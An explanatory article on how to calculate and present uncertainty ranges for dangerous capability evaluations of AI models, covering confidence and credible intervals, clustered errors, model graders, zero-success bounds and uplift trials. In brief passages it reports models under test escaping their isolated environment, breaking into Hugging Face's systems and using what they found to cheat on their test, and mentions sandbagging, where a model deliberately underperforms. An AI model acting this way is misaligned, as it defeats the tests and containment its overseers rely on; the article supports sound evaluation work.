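# Presenting uncertainty ranges in dangerous capability evaluation results

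## What is a dangerous capability result, and what is uncertain about it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The tests mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Some are written exams with a few hundred questions. Others are more like experiments, in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help, or specialists spend days trying to get a model to break into a computer system.

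Developers test their own models, usually before release, and governments and independent evaluators test them too. The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its research into more than 30 frontier systems, meaning the most advanced of their time. Independent evaluators include the nonprofits METR, which measures how well models carry out long software and research tasks, and SecureBio, which builds tests of virology knowledge.

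The results matter because developers have tied consequences to them. At least twelve companies have published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most of the policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

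OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, although it had not yet established that the model met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold.

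The thresholds describe capabilities and are not test scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached this threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance on automated tests, and a committee of its leaders then weighs the results alongside all the other information it has. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach well before a critical level, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The wording of the thresholds may also change. In July 2026, OpenAI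 models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By August, OpenAI was revising its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

An evaluator therefore has to turn a score into a claim about novices and weapons. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 expert-level virology questions. To estimate from that 40% how likely a biological attack has become, the evaluator has to make four inferences, each of which adds a different kind of uncertainty.

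### From the questions asked to similar questions

The 100 questions are a sample of all the questions of that kind the evaluator might have asked. Another hundred could have suited the model a little better or worse, and a model might also answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Sampling uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions, attempts or people. Here it is about ten percentage points either way, and more questions would reduce it. That is easily enough to change a ranking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a recent test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, which on a 100-question test would be a difference of at most one question.

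"Similar" has to mean something quite narrow. The same report gives results for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 279 questions on practical laboratory problems, but the testers left out the 172 questions that need images. The score covers only the other 107, and the report warns against reading it as a score on the whole test.

Leaked questions do more damage, because the sample is then no longer representative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination (test material getting into the training data), so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. That was sensible, but such a small test gives imprecise scores. With 20 items, a score of 50% has a 95% range of roughly 30% to 70%. Cheating makes a score unreliable in much the same way as leaked questions. CSIS's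 *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, recounts that the models that broke into Hugging Face obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test they were taking.

### From the performance elicited to the best obtainable

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, computing budget and any extra training. This evaluator got 40% with this much effort. A more patient or better equipped team might get 55%.

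OpenAI tries to close the gap by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons for this caution. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools that appear a few months after its release, and an attacker can combine two models with different strengths that the evaluator tested only separately. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging.

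Under-elicitation makes the measured score too low. Luck and leaked questions aside, the best obtainable score is at least as high as any score somebody has already obtained, so a symmetrical error bar from 30% to 50% misrepresents what a determined user could reach. Asking ten thousand questions instead of a hundred would only measure the under-elicited performance more precisely.

### From the test to help for a real attacker

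On a hard test, a score of 40% may be better than experts manage. SecureBio found that 31% on the pathogen test is above the median for expert biologists, who were answering questions chosen to fit their own specialisms. In the UK institute's report, the text puts the average for people with biology PhDs at 40–50% on the institute's own biology question set, but the note to the chart puts the expert baseline at 38%. A model that scores 40% is therefore above the chart's baseline but only at the bottom of the range in the text. Human baselines also need error bars, because they come from limited numbers of people.

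A model can clearly outperform experts on written tasks without showing how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The AI Security Institute cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a PhD researcher gives at the bench. CSIS compares two studies that show how much written and laboratory results can differ. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

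The same 40% result can mean very different uplift depending on who the attacker is. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model adds a few more. A novice who gets excellent troubleshooting advice may still lack the materials and practical skill, while a well-funded team may have lacked only the advice.

The uncertainty at this step is about validity, meaning whether the test represents the capability people fear. Weak tests can err in either direction, overstating practical performance or missing behaviour that matters, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of overstatement in which an AI agent's tendency to rely on outdated information may become apparent only in real use. People now commonly complain that tests often fail to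 predict real-world performance, a problem called the "evaluation gap". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus that this gap needs closing.

Evaluators have to assume less about real-world harm when they test something closer to it. The cheapest method compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, and takes days. A test closer to the harm checks for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. The closest test simulates a long part of an attack, with novices working through harmless substitutes for the real steps. Simulations are very expensive, so they tend to have few participants. This increases sampling uncertainty, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that statistical noise can hide a real effect. Simulations can also overstate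 the danger, because they give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find.

### From help to the probability of harm

Even if the evaluator knew the uplift exactly, the probability of an attack would still depend on how many people want to carry one out, how likely they are to try, how well the developer's safeguards hold, and how often such attempts succeed in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with variables of this kind, or surveying experts and forecasters, and reports no consensus on how to do it. If the worry is that the model itself might act harmfully, the unknown is when the model will attempt a harmful task, rather than what an attacker intends. Showing that the model can complete the task is weak evidence about this.

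A risk estimate states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. There are hardly any past cases on that scale from which to estimate a frequency, so most of the uncertainty lies in the assumptions, and two careful people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

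The error bar beside a published score usually covers only sampling uncertainty, because an evaluator can calculate that from the model's answers. Estimating the uncertainty about elicitation, validity and attackers requires outside evidence or judgement. Readers can easily make the large mistake of treating the ten points in "40%, plus or minus 10" as the uncertainty about how dangerous the model is.

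### What the ranges mean

Most printed error bars are confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 95%. If a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew 100 new questions from the same pool and calculated a new range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the model's true success rate on the pool. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the true rate lies between 30% and 50% this time, although many readers take it that way.

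A credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, contains the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model, prior beliefs and the data. An evaluator who starts out thinking every success rate equally likely, and then sees 40 correct answers out of 100, gets a 95% credible interval of about 31% to 50%, almost the same as the confidence interval. If similar models have scored around 30%, and the evaluator gives this history as much weight as another hundred questions, the interval becomes about 29% to 42%. Only the prior differs between the two cases, so an evaluator should publish the prior along with the credible interval.

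Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for twenty quantities and eighteen of the outcomes fall inside, the match is exact. If only twelve do, the ranges were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. Ranges are also poorly calibrated if they are so wide that every outcome falls inside. Judging calibration requires a record of outcomes for many ranges.

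### Ranges for the present and ranges for the future

A model's success rate on a pool of virology questions can be measured now, and an evaluator can narrow the range around it by asking more of the questions, in principle all of them. Testing today cannot settle whether somebody will use a model in a biological attack before 2030, because that could depend on tools, safeguards and motives that do not exist yet. A forecast of whether such an event will happen is itself a probability, say 2%. A range around it, say 0.5% to 5%, expresses doubt about the 2%, and one outcome cannot show whether that range was a good one.

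A capability result describes what a model can do when tested, but relying on it later increasingly requires a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time, because elicitation keeps improving after release. Google designs its alert thresholds around the possibility that a model will reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Both practices involve forecasting, even if the developer doesn't report a range.

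Central banks have far more practice at presenting uncertainty ranges than AI evaluators do. The Bank of England has published fan charts for inflation since 1996, and other central banks have adopted them. A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands that widen with time, each covering a stated probability. These charts have been public for about thirty years, long enough for economists to count how often outcomes landed inside the bands, and for researchers to study what readers understood and whether their expectations changed. Dangerous capability evaluation has no comparable record. The comparison is limited because catastrophes don't produce new data every month as inflation does. It should apply best to how people read a range and how forecasters misjudge their own uncertainty, and much less well to the size of any particular AI risk.

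## How is the error bar on a capability score calculated?

Most error bars on test scores come from the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured average tends to land from the true one. For questions with right and wrong answers, the formula is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share the model got right and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 50 out of 100 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the evaluator repeated the test with new questions, the scores would form something close to a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 50% plus or minus 9.8 points. To halve it, the evaluator needs four times as many questions.

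*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply long-established statistical methods for calculating error bars to tests of language models. Machine learning researchers had long criticised scores published without error bars. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that developers treated evaluations as contests for the highest score, and recommended reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. Meta had already put intervals on many of its Llama 3 results, but Miller thought some were too narrow and others too wide.

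### Questions that come in groups

The formula is right only if each question provides independent evidence. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 laboratory procedures, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a procedure will probably get several of its five questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first.

The within-group correlation measures how alike the scores in a group are. At 0 the questions might as well be unrelated, and at 1 the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. With m questions in each group and a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

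1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of five questions and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 5 points to 8.7, and the interval becomes 50% plus or minus 17 points. The 100 questions give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

Miller recommends calculating a clustered standard error, which uses the scores to measure how strongly results on questions in the same group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, while the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.46. It is hard to guess in advance how much clustering will change the standard error on a given test.

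Ignoring the groups can make an error bar far too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, 6.6 points with five from each of 20, and 9.2 points with ten from each of ten. The ordinary error bars stayed the same width. Nominally 95% intervals contained the true score 69% of the time with 20 templates and 51% with ten.

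The correlation in that set was high, at about 0.74. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 on SWE-bench Verified, whose software tasks come from 12 code repositories, and grouping was much less of a problem there.

Clustered methods work poorly when there are few groups, because the evaluator has only a handful from which to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar questions and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems. But when the score was whether the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. This matters for dangerous capability tests because an attacker can often try again.

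Sometimes nobody has recorded which questions belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the groups from how similar the questions' texts are.

### Small tests

Calculating the interval as plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few questions, the curve can be lopsided. The estimated standard error also shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%, and if a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width.

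Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests to see how often the intervals contained the true success rate. On tests of 100 questions, nominally 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on shorter tests. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is less than 1.96 standard errors from the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval is a credible interval calculated by assuming that all success rates were equally likely before the test. A third method, Clopper–Pearson, gives an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

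For a model that gets 19 questions right out of 20, the methods give the following ranges.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85% to 105% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 76% to 99% |

The range in the first row includes impossible scores, and its lower end is much too high. If a developer had set a threshold at 80%, only the normal approximation would put the model clearly above it.

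Another common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new tests at random from the questions already asked and records how much the average moves. METR uses it for its time horizons. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found the same in separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate.

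Evaluators should adopt the better intervals, which take one line of code. But for a score of 50 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6%, almost the same as the ordinary one. Coverage of 92.5% is a much smaller problem than the 51% coverage Qiu found when an evaluator ignored ten large groups. On a test of about a hundred questions, evaluators should account for the groups first.

### This test, or all tests like it

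So far the error bar has described how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. An evaluator may instead want to know how the model does on the exact questions in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first quantity generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February as AI 800-3.

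Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have the same estimate, but their intervals should differ. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Generalized accuracy also includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Repeating the test reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

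In an example from Miller, each question has its own chance of a correct answer, and these chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two thirds of the variance then comes from inconsistency between runs, and one third from differences between questions. On a test of 100 such questions, the 95% intervals around a score of 50% would be as follows.

| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
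|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 10 | ±2.5 points | ±6.2 points |
| 100 | ±0.8 points | ±5.7 points |

Ten runs give the evaluator 1,000 answers, but using n = 1,000 in the ordinary formula produces the wrong error bar for both quantities. The result, plus or minus 3.1 points, is half the correct width for generalized accuracy. Miller also advises against making a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which rerunning cannot remove.

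Capability thresholds describe abilities, so dangerous capability evaluators will usually want generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy makes sense if the test covers everything that matters, such as every step in one particular attack. Evaluators should state which quantity they report, because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The statistician estimates each AI model's ability individually, but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

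Repeated runs help distinguish differences in question difficulty from inconsistency in the model's answers. Suppose a model averages 50% on two tests. It always gets the same half of the questions right on the first test, but has a 50% chance of getting each question right on the second. The first test's questions differ widely in difficulty, but the results don't vary between runs, so repeating it would waste money. Ten runs of the second test would cut the standard error from 5 points to 1.6.

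The report's experiments use 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a science exam, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy and valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy. Averaging over repeated runs narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy. The mixed model narrowed them further and gave similar estimates of the score.

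In a real example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, while the logic questions differed less from one another. NIST also estimated question difficulty and found that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would miss.

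The mixed model gets its extra precision from assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. An evaluator can partly check these assumptions against the data, but the check is weaker when there are few questions. Arawjo notes that the report covers only right-or-wrong scores, and says it acknowledges that very small benchmarks limit any method of this kind.

### Borrowing information between tasks

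Tests of agents, meaning models that work through long tasks with tools, are often very small. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so evaluators may have only a few tasks for each skill. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the institute, uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to handle such small samples. This statistical model groups attempts by task, tasks by skill and skills into the whole test, and estimates all these levels together.

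The main consequence is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group moves partway towards the average of the others. Suppose an AI model solves four of five tasks in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and averages 40% on other hacking skills. If all success rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the five tasks alone give a 95% credible interval of 36% to 96%. Suppose instead that the skills are similar enough that the 40% average should count as much as ten extra tasks. The estimate for reverse engineering becomes (4 + 4) / (5 + 10), or 53%, with an interval of 29% to 77%. If the model had solved 40 of 50 tasks, the estimate would have moved only from 80% to 73%.

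Pooling keeps the evaluator from making too much of a lucky run on five tasks, but it also hides some of the model's skill if the model really is unusually good at reverse engineering. An evaluator looking for one dangerous skill should therefore show the unpooled figure as well.

How far the estimates move depends on how much the groups appear to differ. With only a few groups, the data give little information about that, so the prior strongly influences the estimates. Luettgau and colleagues compare an AI model's scores on coding and reasoning, using a prior that favours a spread between subjects of less than 0.1 in log-odds (about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%). They had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, so the data outweighed the prior and the estimates stayed close to the raw averages. With five tasks in a group and the spread at 0.1, the group's own results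 would get only about 1% of the weight, so an evaluator who used this prior in a small agent test would barely be measuring each skill separately.

The paper's test on agents uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks. Four older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each task ten times in each setting. They usually solved a given task either every time or never. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success (a beta-binomial model) fitted these results much better than a standard binomial model. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found that repeated agent runs vary more than the binomial formula predicts.

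*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up using the same software, compares the hierarchical method with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The hierarchical method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. That is encouraging, but a strong prior would also make estimates stable, even if they were wrong.

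Priors matter most when a score is near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned when a model passes 25% on some test, and point out that if 25.1% is risky, 24.9% is hardly harmless. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold. If the model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and all rates were considered equally likely beforehand, that probability is about 88%. With the same test result, it falls to about 52% if the evaluator adds the assumption that the new model will resemble earlier ones, which scored 20%, and gives that history the weight of 100 questions.

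Bowyer and colleagues prefer priors that treat all success rates as equally likely, so that the error bars depend on the test alone. Luettgau and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody believes a hard test and an easy one are equally likely to produce a score of 95%. They favour mildly informative priors, which the evaluator writes down for others to criticise. Both positions are reasonable for ordinary benchmarks. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators have particular reason to be wary of priors built on older, weaker models, which pull the estimate down just when a new model has made a jump. Publishing the result under both kinds of prior would let readers see how much the choice affects it.

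### Comparing two models

Evaluators often ask whether a new model is more capable than an older one that the developer has already judged safe. Suppose the old model scores 50% and the new one 60% on the same 100 questions. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent gets a standard error of √(5.0² + 4.9²), or 7 points, for the difference. The 95% interval then runs from −4 to +24 points, so the new model might be no better.

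But both models faced the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Suppose they both got the same 45 right and the same 35 wrong. Of the remaining 20, the new model alone got 15 right and the old model alone got 5. Only these 20 questions help show which model is better. The standard error of the paired difference is 4.4 points, which gives an interval of about +1 to +19 points. Arawjo recommends a small-sample version of this calculation, the Bonett–Price interval, which gives nearly the same answer here. In the worst simulated cases, it did better than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose.

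Miller calls the gain in precision free because it needs no new data, but calculating it takes each question's result, which an outsider comparing two published scores usually won't have.

Running each question several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, once the comparison is paired, inconsistency between runs is usually a bigger source of noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

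Evaluators can calculate in advance how small a difference a test can reliably detect. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, assuming that scores are paired, run-to-run noise is averaged away, and the models agree to a typical degree. By the same formula, the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test could detect a difference of about 9 points, so evaluators would often miss a smaller improvement.

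This is a serious limitation when the safety case depends on finding no difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is too lenient on a short test, because a wide interval can contain the other even when the models differ substantially. A stricter evaluator would decide in advance how large an improvement is tolerable and check that the whole interval for the difference lies below that limit.

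### When a model marks the answers

Many dangerous capability questions have long written answers, and evaluators increasingly use a language model to grade them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a grader by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The reported score is then

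true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

If the true score is 40% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the reported score is 48%. The error is much larger for weak models. A true score of 5% is reported as 23.5%, because most accepted answers are wrong. Adding questions narrows the error bar but doesn't correct this error.

To correct the score, an evaluator needs people to grade a sample of the same answers. The evaluator can then apply the formula in reverse: (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 40%. The correction has its own uncertainty. If the test has 100 questions, and the evaluator estimated the grader's two rates from a separate set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the interval is about 40% plus or minus 18 percentage points. With a perfect grader, it would be plus or minus 10 points.

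This step is necessary even when the grader and people agree closely. Arawjo simulated studies with no real difference to find, then ran standard tests on the raw grades. With ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a small, consistent bias barely reduces agreement, and it is easy to mistake for a real effect when the grader has little other noise.

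Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which the evaluator averages the automated grades for all the answers, then adds the average gap between human and automated grades on a sample of those answers. With a moderately good automated grader, the result is about as precise as one from one and a half times as many human grades alone. The sample must be random, and Arawjo's software won't report results with fewer than 15 human grades.

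A grader may be more lenient towards one model's style of writing, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that one set of human grades can correct the scores of several models. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead. For a virology test, grading separate samples for each model takes more time from people who can tell a workable protocol from one that only sounds plausible.

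### What the formulas leave out

All these intervals describe a larger pool of questions from which the test is assumed to be a random draw. Miller acknowledges that this pool is hypothetical. Experts write virology questions rather than drawing them at random from all possible ones, and test builders may drop those that turn out to be too easy. The interval applies to further questions written and selected in the same way, and no formula can extend it to the problems an attacker would meet.

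A formula also cannot detect leaked questions. Evaluators have to prevent leaks through the design of the test. A program that NIST announced in July 2026 does this by keeping its questions out of developers' reach, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Poor elicitation also doesn't show up in the data, nor does any gap between performance on the test and in real use. Princeton scholars, who tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that their preliminary findings are consistent with a growing number of field reports of such a gap for AI agents.

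## What does it show when a test finds no dangerous capability?

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a hacking task, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for its success rate. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the model can never succeed, which 20 failures can't prove.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real software tasks. METR examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without more work. The original chart showed the interval around this zero result as [0, 0]. METR replaced the chart on 13 August 2025 and acknowledged the mistake in the page's changelog.

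### An upper bound for zero successes

An evaluator can still calculate which success rates the 20 failures make implausible. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. At any higher rate, 20 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. This bound is one-sided because a rate can't be below zero. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, which puts its upper limit at 17%.

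A shortcut called the rule of three estimates the upper bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Taking logarithms of the equation for n attempts gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3.

| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
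| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

For METR's 15 rejected submissions, the exact bound is 18%.

Even at a 13.9% success rate, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 78% of the time. The 13.9% bound is also too low if the attempts in the test were not independent. An evaluator could get 20 failures by running four tasks five times each, but the agents that Luettgau and colleagues tested usually solved a task either every time or never. If repeated runs of a task always give the same result, the 20 failures are only four pieces of evidence, and the model might be able to solve up to 53% of tasks of that kind.

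### "No significant difference" and "no important difference"

Uplift trials can also fail to detect uplift, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, whose participants had very little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

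The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

"No significant difference" means the data are compatible with no effect. "No important difference" is a much stronger claim, because the data must also rule out every effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio is inside the interval, so in relative terms the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to detect.

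The trial lacked statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers had aimed for 90%, but far fewer people finished than they or the forecasters they surveyed had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, it would have needed roughly 1,100 novices to have a 95% chance of detecting that effect.

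Some of the other results suggest that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Their conclusion that the models gave a modest benefit is reasonable, but the interval doesn't rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

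An equivalence test can support a claim of no important difference by checking the data against upper and lower limits set in advance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test for uplift studies that find no statistically significant effect. It also recommends that studies have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

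The novice trial rules out a fivefold increase, since its whole interval lies below 5, but it does not rule out a twofold one. Five seems too high a limit for judging safety, because a model that quadrupled the number of novices able to make a virus would pass. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat the ratio as infinite, and as a warning of a new capability, when nobody succeeds without the model, but that could easily happen by chance in a small trial. Even if all 76 people in the internet group had failed, the upper bound on their success rate would have been 3.9%.

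### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that completes a simulated attack without cheating has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may still have the ability. It may have run out of computing budget, got stuck on something irrelevant, or held back. A test therefore gives a lower bound on capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the evaluator elicited the capability.

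In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. In later AISI tests in 2026, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

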